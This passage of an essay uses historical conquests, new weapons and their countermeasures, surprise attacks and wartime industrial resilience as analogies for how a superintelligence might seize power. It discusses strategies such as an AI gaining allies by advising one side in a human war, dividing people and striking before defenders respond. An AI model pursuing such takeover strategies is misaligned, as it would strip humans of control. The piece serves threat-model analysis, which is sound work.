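The Spanish conquest of Mexico is probably the most popular historical analogy for a takeover by superintelligence. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, Joshua Fox cited the conquests of Mexico and Peru as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. He wrote that a few hundred men with superior technology had twice defeated an empire of millions.

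Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, some 16 horses and a few cannon. Spanish steel armour stopped most arrows and the obsidian blades of Aztec swords, and steel swords kept their point and edge through a long fight. Horsemen could ride down infantry who had never seen a horse. Guns were slow to fire and short of powder, and probably mattered more for frightening men than for killing them.

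These advantages did not win the war on their own. In November 1519 Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. The inhabitants drove him out in June 1520 and killed several hundred Spaniards in one night, even though he had gained men by absorbing an expedition sent from Cuba to arrest him. The Aztecs also adapted quickly, fixing captured Spanish blades to long poles for use against horses and driving stakes into the lake bed to stop Spanish boats.

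Cortés came back in 1521 with roughly 900 Spaniards, 13 small warships built to control the lake, and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, by some estimates well over 100,000. Most of the allies came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and from subject cities that changed sides. The allies carried the supplies, filled in the canals and did much of the fighting. Smallpox had swept through the capital and killed Moctezuma's successor within months of his taking power. It also killed Cortés's allies, but few Spaniards, and Cortés helped choose replacements for some of the dead lords. Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521 after a siege of about eleven weeks.

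Much of what we know comes from the victors. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish chroniclers wrote to present the conquest as a just war. They had reason to praise their own courage and understate how much they owed to Tlaxcala.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, makes the most careful use of the analogy in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He rejects as simplistic the idea that a would-be military conqueror must begin with more power than everyone else combined. Cortés had a tiny fraction of Aztec power and still won, with technology that was better but hardly godlike. Kokotajlo also credits Cortés's skill in diplomacy and strategy, perhaps learned from earlier Spanish conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, trained to use it, would have taken Mexico.

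In Grace's discussion, one critic replied that the Spanish won because of disease and the capture of leaders. Another said that far more than a few hundred men had fought, since local rebels joined the Spanish in the mistaken belief that the rebels would be in charge afterwards. Kokotajlo accepted the point about allies but argued that an AI could find allies too, by advising one side in a human war and ending up in charge when it was over. On disease, he points out that Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal a few years before Cortés landed, without help from any epidemic. He also argues that even after losing 90 percent of their population, the Aztecs would have been far stronger on paper than the Spanish. But an epidemic can wreck a chain of command, and then numbers matter little. The 90 percent figure is also wrong for this purpose, since Mexico's population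 took about a century to fall that far and had suffered only one great epidemic by 1521.

Kokotajlo's reply is a good one, but it does not argue that a technology can be decisive on its own. If he is right, a superintelligence might take over without being overwhelmingly strong, by persuading and dividing people and using ordinary weapons well, as Cortés did. But Cortés needed an army of allies, and Kokotajlo's thought experiment about the 500 warriors suggests that steel and horses would not have been enough.

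### Omdurman and opponents who can answer

At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, a weapon came much closer to winning alone. About 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under General Herbert Kitchener faced roughly 50,000 followers of the Khalifa, Sudan's ruler. Kitchener had Maxim machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats on the Nile. The Khalifa's men had spears, swords, old rifles and a few captured cannon, but nothing to match the Maxims. They charged across open ground in daylight, and about 11,000 of them died, compared with 48 of Kitchener's troops.

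Even at Omdurman, the weapon's success depended on how its victims fought. In 1883 the same Sudanese movement had wiped out an Egyptian column equipped with field guns and machine guns by cutting it off from water and attacking it in wooded country. Kitchener had also spent two years building a railway to get his army and its supplies to Omdurman.

In December 1899, fifteen months later, the British army lost three battles in one week to the Boers, farmers of mostly Dutch descent in South Africa. The Boers had German magazine rifles and some modern artillery and machine guns. At Magersfontein they had dug trenches at the foot of a hill, where British gunners did not expect them. Britain eventually won the war, but needed more than two years and over 400,000 troops to do it.

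An opponent with modern weapons can inflict some of the same damage on the attacker, and he usually knows enough about the attacker's weapon to dig in, disperse or copy it. Having the equipment does not guarantee that he will. Iraq had some of the best tanks the Soviet Union exported, but parked them behind piles of sand instead of digging them in. Observers can also draw the wrong lesson from a war. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military writing on the war focused on technology and joint operations and neglected the superior training that Biddle considered essential.

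A superintelligence might beat the best human armies much as the American cavalry beat the Republican Guard, by quickly finding a mistake they had failed to correct. Biddle's simulations make this more plausible, since one uncorrected error was enough to lose the battle. But the cavalry needed tanks, crews, aircraft and fuel to exploit the Guard's mistake, and a superintelligence would need something similar. Its advantage would come from using a whole arsenal better than anyone else, much more than from any single new invention.

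## How fast defenders answered poison gas, the magnetic mine and radar at sea

The two world wars offer the best record of how quickly a modern opponent responds to a new weapon. The main combatants had similar science and industry, so each could study what the other invented, and historians can date most of the responses. The first section used an invented 30-day attack to illustrate response time, and these dates give real response times.

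### Gas at Ypres

On 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French line. Many men in its path choked to death and most of the others fled, which left a gap about four miles wide. The Germans advanced about two miles and stopped. Their high command had treated the attack as a trial and held few reserves ready to follow it. More than a week earlier, a German deserter had told the French about the cylinders and shown them his protective pad, but French commanders did little.

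Chlorine dissolves in water and reacts with common chemicals, so chemists could suggest a defence as soon as they knew what the gas was. Two days after the first attack, Canadian soldiers were breathing through wet cloths. By 3 May the British army had begun to issue cotton wool wrapped in muslin. The Black Veil followed later that month. It was a pad that the physiologist John Scott Haldane soaked in chlorine-absorbing salts, with glycerine to keep it moist. The Hypo helmet followed in early summer. It was a chemically treated hood designed by the Newfoundland army doctor Cluny Macpherson, and the whole British army had it by 6 July, 75 days after the first attack.

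The hood gave poor protection against phosgene, a deadlier gas. British chemists learned that a phosgene attack was coming and changed the solution the hood was soaked in, so troops already had better hoods when the Germans released the gas against them on 19 December. The box respirator, which became standard British equipment around the start of 1917, drew air through a canister of charcoal and chemicals that trapped many gases, including some that nobody had yet used. Germany then turned to mustard gas, which burns the skin, so a mask alone could not stop the injuries. Protection also varied between armies, and at Caporetto in October 1917 German gas killed hundreds of Italians whose masks were poor.

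### The mine at Shoeburyness

An ordinary sea mine of 1939 floated on a cable, which minesweepers could cut, and exploded when a ship touched it. A magnetic mine lay on the seabed without a cable and exploded when a ship's steel hull disturbed the magnetic field around it. Germany began laying magnetic mines off British ports in September 1939. Hans Langsdorff, captain of the German warship *Graf Spee*, told a British prisoner that this secret weapon would decide the war. According to *Fighting the Secret Weapons*, a British wartime account, he said that German technicians had looked for an antidote for eight years without finding one, and added, "Now the British navy has to start where we began".

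The British had laid magnetic mines in 1918 and tested a magnetic sweep in July 1939, according to HyperWar's *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*, a transcription of Britain's official naval history. But they could not design a reliable sweep until they knew exactly what magnetic change set off the German mine. On 16 September an explosion damaged the steamer *City of Paris* without piercing her hull, which suggested that a mine had gone off without touching her. According to Stanley (2020), in *Minesweeping in the Second World War*, the British became certain of this only in early October, when ships sank off Swansea in a channel that minesweepers had cleared many times. In November, mines of all kinds sank 27 merchant ships, and for a time only one of the three deep channels into the Thames was open.

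At ten in the evening on 22 November, sentries at Shoeburyness, on the Thames estuary, saw an aircraft drop something into shallow water. The navy sent two officers from HMS Vernon, its mine and torpedo school. They found the mine at low tide before dawn, took an impression of one of its fastenings so that a workshop could make a non-magnetic spanner, and went back at the next low tide. Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry unscrewed the first detonator. His colleague watched from a distance so that somebody would know what had gone wrong if the mine exploded. It was safe by four that afternoon. The mine reached Vernon the next day, and the staff there worked out its mechanism in twelve hours.

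The magnetic mine exploded when the vertical part of the magnetic field around it changed. Ships built in the northern hemisphere, which have their north magnetic pole pointing down, caused this kind of change. Defenders responded with degaussing, which cancelled a ship's magnetism, usually with an electric cable round the hull. According to *"D.G." Fitting* (1940), a report in New Zealand's Evening Post, degaussing took about three months to perfect and between one and 20 days to fit to a ship. Defenders also used the LL sweep, in which vessels towed long floating cables and sent pulses of current through them to explode mines at a distance. The first four LL trawlers started work on 28 March 1940.

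That was 207 days after war broke out. The British needed 13 days to get strong evidence of what they were facing, another 69 to get a mine into the laboratory, and 125 more to send the first proper sweepers to sea. The analysis took only twelve hours of that time.

Germany responded with mines of reversed polarity, which forced sweepers to cover every field twice, and with devices that delayed the explosion. In October 1940 it introduced a mine triggered by the noise of ships. This time the British recovered a specimen within weeks. According to Stanley, before the end of the year ships were widely carrying a vibrating hammer that set these mines off.

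### Radar and torpedoes in the Atlantic

Submarines at this time had to surface regularly to recharge their batteries, and they preferred to do it at night. British patrol aircraft had carried radar with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres since 1940, but the radar lost contact in the last kilometre of the approach, when the aircrew still could not see the submarine. In June 1942 the aircraft began to attack with the Leigh Light, a powerful searchlight that the aircrew switched on at that point.

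German submarines began carrying Metox, a receiver that detected radar signals, in August. A radar signal has to travel to the submarine and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while the signal reaching the submarine weakens only with the square. At twice the distance, the echo is a sixteenth as strong and the signal at the submarine is a quarter as strong. A submarine with Metox could therefore usually detect the radar and dive before the aircraft found it.

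In March 1943 the British introduced radar with a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, which the German Metox receiver could not detect. Germany lost 41 submarines in May, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. More escort ships, long-range aircraft, small aircraft carriers and better codebreaking, which came into use around the same time, also contributed. German engineers had already taken a 10-centimetre set from a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam in February. But for months the German navy suspected that aircraft were following signals from Metox itself, a theory that a captured British airman encouraged. Naxos, a receiver for the new wavelength, appeared in September and gave only short warning.

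On 20 September 1943 German submarines began a convoy battle using a new torpedo that steered towards the noise of propellers, and sank three escorts. German crews claimed about a dozen. By the end of the month, American escorts on the Atlantic routes were towing noise-makers that were louder than their propellers. The British called these decoys Foxer. The torpedo circled the decoy until its batteries ran down. The Allies had expected such a weapon and had been using a homing torpedo of their own since May. Foxer also drowned out the ship's sonar.

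| New weapon | First use | First countermeasure | Wide fielding | Lag to first countermeasure | Lag to wide fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas | 22 April 1915 | Cotton pads, 3 May 1915 | Hypo helmets, 6 July 1915 | 11 days | 75 days |
| Magnetic mine | September 1939 | Improvised sweep explodes a mine, 20 October 1939 | LL sweeps and degaussing, spring 1940 | About 7 weeks | 7 months or more |
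| Acoustic mine | October 1940 | Towed noise-makers, autumn 1940 | Vibrating hammers, end of 1940 | Weeks | Under 3 months |
| Metre-wave radar with searchlight | June 1942 | Metox, August 1942 | Autumn 1942 | About 2 months | About 4 months |
| Centimetre-wave radar | March 1943 | Naxos, September 1943 | Winter of 1943–44 | About 6 months | About 9 months |
| Acoustic torpedo | 20 September 1943 | Towed decoy, end of September 1943 | American Atlantic escorts, end of September 1943 | About 10 days | About 10 days |

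The dates for wide fielding are rough, because "wide" means a whole army in one row and a few dozen ships in another.

### What makes the lag short or long

A captured specimen helped the British enormously with the magnetic mine because they already knew what they needed to find out. The Rotterdam radar shows that a specimen alone is not enough. German engineers had largely given up on centimetre waves, and the people who understood the captured set did not decide what submarines should carry.

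Defenders' existing knowledge of the science mattered at least as much. The British had studied the magnetism of ships before the war while developing magnetic mines, and this work "formed the groundwork" for degaussing, according to The Engineer's *November 1945 how Britain went on the offensive with magnetic mines*. Defenders also already understood the science behind chlorine, which any chemist could neutralise, and the acoustic torpedo. A weapon based on principles unknown to the defender would take longer to counter, and a superintelligence might well produce one.

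Scientists also need to reach someone who can give orders. Ouvry's findings on the beach reached the head of the navy in seven hours. Dönitz did not set up a scientific staff for naval operations until December 1943, after the worst of his defeat.

The defender then has to produce the countermeasure in quantity. Britain made 2.5 million Hypo helmets, and France made about 29 million M2 masks. At its peak, degaussing ships used 1,200 miles of cable a week, and the work competed with repairs in crowded shipyards. A country already using every factory and electrician would have had to give up other work.

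Production explains much of the delay between the first fix and one that everyone has, but the first fix is also usually a bad one. The British tried a ship with a huge magnet in its bows, but it exploded mines so close that it kept damaging itself. They tried bombers carrying a magnetic coil, but these cleared only a narrow path that nobody could mark. Even the LL trawlers were seriously damaged by the first mines they exploded, so the navy had to strengthen all seventy then being fitted out, according to HyperWar. In February 1943 a minister told Parliament that demagnetising stations had "long since" existed in Allied ports around the world (Hansard, 1943). Unlike a vaccine, a software patch can skip most of this trial and error.

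Defenders can reduce their losses before the full fix is ready. On 21 November 1939 the British put out the lights in the Thames estuary, which had helped German ships and submarines place their mines, and stopped traffic there at night. The official history credits this with immediate relief. Mines sank about 121,000 tons of merchant shipping in November and about 35,500 tons in March 1940, a fall of 71 percent that came almost entirely before the LL trawlers started work. The fall was partly due to Germany's shortage of magnetic mines. Germany had made only about 1,500 when war broke out, and it laid 470 in the first three months.

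This shortage is the best reason to doubt that defenders will always have time to respond. If Germany had waited until it had 20,000 magnetic mines, about as many as it had contact mines, and laid them all in a few weeks, Britain might have lost the use of its main ports long before the 207 days had passed. According to the official history, a larger supply could have made the situation critical even in early 1940. At Ypres, too, the attackers revealed the weapon before they were ready to exploit it. A patient attacker would build up its stock first, though every extra month of production would give spies and deserters more to report.

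### Secrets that lasted

Some advantages survived for years. From 1941 the British read much of the German navy's radio traffic, which was enciphered on the Enigma machine. The Germans investigated several times and concluded that Enigma was safe. The British limited who saw the decrypts and often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to "find" a target they already knew about, so that the Germans had an ordinary explanation for an attack. The secret became widely known only in 1974. But access to the traffic was fragile. In February 1942 the German submarine service added a fourth rotor to its machines as a precaution, and the British could not read its main Atlantic traffic for about ten months.

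The proximity fuse was a tiny radio inside a shell that set off the shell near its target. By some estimates it made shells five to ten times as lethal. American warships first shot down an aircraft with it in January 1943, but the Allies held it back from land fighting in Europe until December 1944 for fear that the Germans would find an unexploded shell and copy the fuse. At sea, unexploded shells sank, and an enemy pilot who survived an attack could easily have mistaken the fuse's effect for good gunnery.

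Stealth aircraft kept their advantage for a different reason, which is that even an opponent who knows about them needs years and a great deal of money to rebuild his air defences. The United States revealed the F-117 in 1988, and it still flew over Baghdad in 1991 without loss. Under the fourth-power rule, cutting an aircraft's radar reflection to a ten-thousandth reduces the range at which a given radar can detect it only to a tenth, but that opens wide gaps between radar stations. Defenders can adapt in part, and in 1999 a Yugoslav missile crew shot down an F-117.

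In the first two cases the enemy saw the effect without learning the cause, and in the third the enemy knew the cause but lacked the means to counter it. All three also made large existing forces more effective. The codebreakers needed escorts and aircraft to act on what they read, and the fuse needed guns to fire it. Keeping the secrets also limited their use, so the Allied armies went without the fuse for almost two years.

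### Germany's wonder weapons

German propaganda promised weapons that would reverse the war, and two of them came as a shock. The V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead of nearly a ton, first hit London in June 1944. In July the British moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast, where crews could fire over the sea using new radar, automatic aiming and the proximity fuse. The guns shot down about 17 percent of the V-1s they engaged in the first week and about 74 percent by late August.

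No defence could stop the V-2, a ballistic missile that fell faster than sound, once it was in flight. The first one hit London on 8 September 1944. The V-2 was almost perfectly resistant to countermeasures, but Germany used it on too small a scale for it to be decisive. Germany fired just over 3,000, each with a warhead of about a ton. Together they carried less explosive than the bombs Allied aircraft dropped on Dresden in three days in February 1945. They often missed by miles, so they could kill thousands of civilians but could not reliably hit a dock or a headquarters. Germany fired more V-2s at Antwerp than at any other city, but Antwerp went on supplying the Allied armies.

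Germany's jet fighter, the Me 262, was faster than any aircraft the Allies had in service in large numbers, and its Type XXI submarine was much faster underwater than earlier submarines. Germany built more than 1,400 of the jets but lacked the fuel, pilots and reliable engines to fly most of them, and only two Type XXI submarines left on combat patrol before the surrender. By then Allied bombers and armies were destroying the resources both weapons depended on.

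A V-2 with an atomic warhead could have been decisive, but Germany was years away from a bomb. Nuclear-armed ballistic missiles arrived about a decade later, when both the United States and the Soviet Union were building them.

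## What surprise attacks won, from Pearl Harbor to Iran

Several governments since 1941 have avoided Germany's mistake with the magnetic mine by preparing in secret and striking with everything at once. Their first blows usually succeeded, but how much of the advantage remained a year or five years later has to be judged separately.

### Why warnings fail

The political scientist Richard Betts, quoted in *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, says strategic surprise occurs when "the victim does not appreciate whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike." So a government can expect a war and still be surprised by its date or method.

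Betts (1982) found in *Surprise Attack* that victims have often had plenty of warning. Stalin knew a good deal about German plans in 1941 but believed he could avert an attack by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. Warnings fail partly because they arrive among many contradictory signals and partly because acting on them is expensive. Israel mobilised its reserves in May 1973 for an Egyptian attack that never came, which made its leaders slower to mobilise in October, when the attack was real. In the timing condition, the time to notice an attack therefore includes the time to persuade somebody to act.

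A surprise attack is strong because the victim's forces are out of position, but this advantage soon fades as the survivors disperse and man their guns. According to The Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016), the military historian Trevor Dupuy's models multiplied an attacker's combat power by about 2.24 for complete surprise and 1.10 for minor surprise, with the effect shrinking by a third each day until it was gone after three days. An attacker with half the defender's combat power that achieved complete surprise would therefore fight at 1.12 times the defender's strength on the first day, about 0.91 on the second, about 0.71 on the third and 0.5 on the fourth. Dupuy derived his values by judging the gap between his models' predictions and real battles, and he never validated them against his data, so the figures are only rough.

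A surprise attack can also destroy assets such as aircraft parked in rows, and that part of the advantage lasts until the victim replaces them.

### When to spend a secret

Using a secret usually puts it at risk. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, therefore treated cracked codes, spies and new weapons as the same kind of resource, and modeled when an owner should risk one and when to save it for something more important.

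To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, a secret works only once, and it has a 10 percent chance of leaking in any year its owner doesn't use it. The owner should use it only on a five or a six. Under that policy, the secret is worth about 4.6 before each roll. Keeping it for another year is worth 90 percent of that, about 4.1, which is more than using it on a four but less than using it on a five. If the chance of a leak were 40 percent, the owner should use it on a three or higher.

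A sensible owner therefore holds back in small disputes, and rivals who judge him by those disputes will misjudge him in a large one. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large. He also thought that better observation technology might increase the potential for surprise and deception rather than reduce it.

### Pearl Harbor

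On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii with about 350 aircraft from six carriers. The Americans could read Japan's diplomatic cipher and had sent their Pacific commanders a war warning ten days earlier. That morning an army radar station detected the first wave about 50 minutes before it arrived, but the officer on duty took it for a flight of American bombers due from California.

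The attack on Pearl Harbor killed about 2,400 Americans and destroyed nearly 190 US aircraft, while Japan lost 29 of its own. Bombs and torpedoes hit all eight battleships in the harbour.

| Battleship | Damage | Return to service |
|---|---|---|
| *Pennsylvania*, *Maryland*, *Tennessee* | Light to moderate | Early 1942 |
| *Nevada* | Torpedo and bomb hits; crew ran her aground | Late 1942 |
| *California* | Sank upright in shallow water | Early 1944 |
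| *West Virginia* | Sank upright in shallow water | Mid-1944 |
| *Oklahoma* | Capsized | Never |
| *Arizona* | Magazine exploded | Never |

All but three of the roughly twenty ships that the attack on Pearl Harbor sank or damaged returned to service. The harbour was shallow enough for divers and engineers to raise the sunken battleships, so the Americans might have lost more if Japan had won in deep water. The Pacific Fleet's three aircraft carriers were elsewhere that day, and the attackers left the repair yards and fuel tanks alone. Six months later, at Midway, American carriers sank four of the six Japanese carriers that had launched the attack. By the time Japan surrendered, the United States had commissioned 17 new carriers of the Essex class alone.

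The attack on Pearl Harbor, now invoked in warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", gained Japan time. In about five months its forces took Malaya, the Philippines and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But American planners had already doubted that the fleet could rescue the Philippines quickly, so the raid may have contributed less to these conquests than it seems. Japan's leaders also needed the Americans to tire of the war and negotiate, and the attack made that much less likely. Congress declared war the next day with one dissenting vote, and the United States went on to win.

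### Barbarossa

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with about three million men. By the Soviet count, the Red Army lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day. By the end of the year it had lost about 3.1 million men killed, captured or missing, more than the force that had faced the Germans in June. It had also lost roughly 20,500 of the 22,600 tanks it had at the start.

Few armies have survived anything like the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. On 3 July General Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, wrote in his diary that the campaign had been won within two weeks. On 11 August he wrote that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. The Soviet Union had called up about five million reservists in the first weeks, and by the end of the year it had moved some 1,500 factories east, out of the invaders' reach. On 5 December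 the Red Army counterattacked outside Moscow. In 1942 Soviet factories built about 24,000 tanks, several times Germany's output.

Surprise accounts for only part of the Soviet losses. The largest encirclements, around Kiev in September and west of Moscow in October, came months after the invasion began, and by German counts each yielded more than half a million prisoners. German skill and Stalin's refusal to let armies retreat in time probably explain more of those losses than the surprise in June does. The invasion caused far more destruction than Pearl Harbor, yet Germany could not defeat the Soviet Union before it rebuilt its forces. By the end of December, Germany had lost about 830,000 men killed, wounded or missing, and it had fewer reserves than the Soviet Union to replace them.

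### June 1967

Israel's air strike of 5 June 1967 is probably the most successful surprise attack of the last hundred years. Israel had about 200 combat aircraft and kept only a dozen at home for defence. Its planners knew that Egyptian fighters patrolled at dawn, so they timed the first wave for the hour after the patrols landed, when many senior Egyptian officers were driving to work. The pilots flew low to avoid radar. They broke up the runways with special bombs so that aircraft could not take off, then attacked the aircraft on the ground. Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm an aircraft in about ten minutes, which let each one fly several missions that day.

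By evening Israel had destroyed about 400 aircraft, some 300 of them Egyptian, and had lost about 19. Its army then took the Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights in less than a week, against armies with no air cover.

The Soviet Union replaced most of Egypt's lost aircraft within about a year. Egypt also built concrete shelters for them, and later a dense belt of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles along the Suez Canal, so the same strike would not have worked again. Egypt and Israel fought across the canal in 1969 and 1970. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israel lost about 100 aircraft and about 2,600 soldiers, roughly three times its 1967 death toll, but it recovered within days and had troops on the Egyptian side of the canal by the end of the month.

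According to Lindley and Schildkraut's *Is War Rational?*, many writers think Egypt's President Sadat knew he could not win the 1973 war militarily and hoped it would create enough international pressure to regain the land Egypt lost in 1967. Egypt got the Sinai back under the 1979 peace treaty. Israel still holds the Golan Heights and controls the West Bank, so some of what it won in 1967 has lasted. But its command of the air did not prevent the next two wars.

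### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran with about 200 aircraft and with drones that its agents had hidden inside the country. Ukraine had used similar hidden drones against Russian airfields twelve days earlier. In the first hours Israel killed the head of Iran's armed forces, the commander of its Revolutionary Guards and several nuclear scientists. The United States and Iran had expected to hold talks two days later. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests that Iran probably misread Israel, as Israel had misread Hamas in October 2023. On 22 June American bombers dropped the largest conventional bombs in their arsenal on Iran's buried enrichment plants, which concentrate the form of uranium needed for nuclear weapons.

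The strikes stopped Iran's uranium enrichment. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and about sixteen months later, in October 2026, not even Israel alleged that Iran was enriching uranium, according to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). Before the strikes, Israel and the United States had said that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had seen no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme.

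The uranium itself was harder to destroy. Before the attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade and enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA's head said in March 2026 that a little more than 200 kilograms, enough for four or five bombs, probably remained in tunnels at Isfahan. Those tunnels appear largely undamaged. Diplomats say they also house a new enrichment plant, but the IAEA does not know its condition and has lost track of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors had access to every declared site until the bombing. They have seen none of the seven attacked sites since, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. The attackers destroyed most of the known plant, but they now know much less about what remains.

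Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. This time the United States had openly assembled forces in the region for weeks, so the surprise was the timing. Khamenei's son succeeded him and the government survived. Iran fired missiles and drones at American allies around the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil supplies.

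A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June both broke down. On 1 December Iran was still trying to close the strait, tankers were hitting mines, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Último Segundo's *Programa nuclear do Irã entra em fase de máxima incerteza* (2026) cites a British newspaper's report, based on satellite images, that Iran was rebuilding damaged sites and building new ones, including one under a mountain near Natanz. In November American and Israeli officials were discussing another offensive, according to a CBS report cited in JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026).

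President Trump says he would do it again to keep Iran from getting a bomb, and Iran does not have one. It is impossible to know whether Iran would have built one without the strikes. But two of the world's strongest air forces attacked by surprise twice and had not secured the outcome after a year and a half, and the retaliation did damage. Vice President Vance blamed the war for his party's loss of the Senate that November.

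### Counting surprise attacks

Four famous cases may not be representative, and a few scholars have studied larger groups. *Backfire* (Helfstein 2011) compared centrally planned surprise attacks from 1950 to 1990. The attackers usually caught their opponents unprepared but rarely achieved their strategic aims. The attacks did not deter the victims from fighting, and the wars that followed were no less deadly.

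Bennett and Stam found in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* that strategic surprise had little effect, on average, on how long wars lasted. They used hazard analysis, which estimates how likely a war is to end at each point, given that it has lasted that long. Their finding is evidence against the idea that a surprise attack makes a war short, though a few wars that began with one could still have been very quick.

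Lindley and Schildkraut counted who won 79 large wars between 1815 and 1991. The states that started these wars won 55 percent of them, but only 33 percent of the 23 wars since 1945. Their data show who started each war, not whether the attack was a surprise, and 23 wars is a small sample. They also cite an earlier study, which found that in twentieth-century wars between great powers, the side that attacked first won 67 percent of the time.

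A weaker state has more reason to risk a surprise attack. If weaker states choose surprise more often, surprise attackers may lose more often than other attackers even if surprise helps them. None of these studies can show how the same attackers would have done without it.

### Where surprise lasted

In September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked what was left of Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway region inside its borders with an Armenian population. The defenders gave up in about a day, more than 100,000 people fled to Armenia, and the separatist government dissolved itself. The area was small, Azerbaijan had the means to finish in days, and the losers had no territory left to rebuild in. Azerbaijan was also much stronger and had blocked the only road to Armenia for nine months, so surprise probably reduced its casualties more than it decided the outcome.

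Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in August 1990 looked much the same. Iraq overran the small country in about two days, and the Kuwaitis could not have rebuilt an army by themselves. Iraq lost Kuwait seven months later because a far richer coalition drove it out. A lasting result therefore also depends on outsiders being unable or unwilling to reverse it. Israel met the first two conditions in 1967, but the Soviet Union rearmed the losers. Japan and Germany attacked countries that were too big to occupy before those countries' factories replaced the losses.

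Someone who attacked every government at once would leave no outsider to come to the rescue, but would have to win everywhere before the survivors recovered. A nuclear first strike aims at a smaller set of targets, the arsenals, but leaves populations who can rebuild. To preserve the victory, the attacker would need soldiers and inspectors in every country that could rearm, or machines that could do their work.

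## How German industry and Ukraine's power grid survived heavy attack

The Soviet Union recovered from the German invasion partly by moving factories out of the invaders' reach. Few countries have that much room, but any country can make its economy harder to knock out. Dispersal spreads production over many small sites, so each strike destroys little. Redundancy means having more capacity, stocks and spare parts than normal life requires. Hardening protects sites with concrete, earth or air defences. All three raise the number of successful strikes an attacker needs, which gives defenders more time. Germany relied on them from 1943 to 1945, and Ukraine has done so since Russia began its campaign against the Ukrainian power grid in October 2022.

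### Ball bearings and aircraft

In 1943 American planners looked for a component that all German weapons needed. They chose ball bearings, which reduce friction in the moving parts of engines and guns, because plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's supply. Most evidence about the results comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a team of civilians and officers who followed the Allied armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, and questioned most of the surviving leaders.

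On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt, and 36 did not return. The plants' September output fell to 35 percent of its level before the raid. A second raid on 14 October also did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers and did not return for four months. Germany put one official in charge of recovery and gave him unlimited priority for men and materials. He spread the industry over more sites, while engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings and factories drew on their stocks. The machine tools had survived much better than the buildings. By autumn 1944 output was back to its old level, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

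Bearings may still have been a good target. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, said after the war that continuous attacks would have critically weakened arms production in two months and stopped it in four. His estimate assumes that German industry could not have managed with far fewer bearings.

In the early 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson criticised economic models that fixed the amount of each input a product needed, because they ruled out substitution and so made the loss of any important input look crippling. According to a column on VoxEU, an economics website, he pointed out that much German equipment used ball bearings where plain ones would do. When ball bearings became scarce, manufacturers could save them for the uses that had no alternative.

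Suppose 30 percent of a country's bearings go into machines that cannot work without them. If an attacker destroys half the supply, the government can keep all those machines running by giving them priority for what is left. They begin to stop only if the attacker destroys more than 70 percent of the supply and keeps it destroyed.

Britain did something similar with food. Before the war it bought nearly two-thirds of its calories abroad. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first months, but calories per person stayed almost constant. Olson thought rich countries could adapt this way because so much of what they used went to inessential purposes. Some poorer countries that grew nearly all their own food did worse.

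The Allies also dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft factories in the last week of February 1944, and within weeks they had hit every aircraft plant they knew of. Yet Germany accepted more new aircraft in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the raids began. Speer's ministry had taken over production, cut the number of aircraft types and split the work among small sites that bombers could hardly hit. It also had spare capacity, since much of German industry worked a single shift throughout the war.

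These aircraft helped Germany little. American escort pilots claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 German fighters a month from January to March 1944, and Germany could replace aircraft faster than experienced pilots. German generals said they had only 80 operational planes to oppose the Normandy landings in June. The Survey could not find out what had happened to the rest, and suspected that some had existed only in inflated production figures.

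### Oil and railways

Oil was different. Germany had little natural oil and made most of its aviation fuel from coal in 13 large synthetic plants. The synthetic fuel was already a substitute for natural oil, and Germany had no other to turn to. The plants were also too big and complicated to split into smaller sites. The Allies attacked them repeatedly from May 1944, and their output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September.

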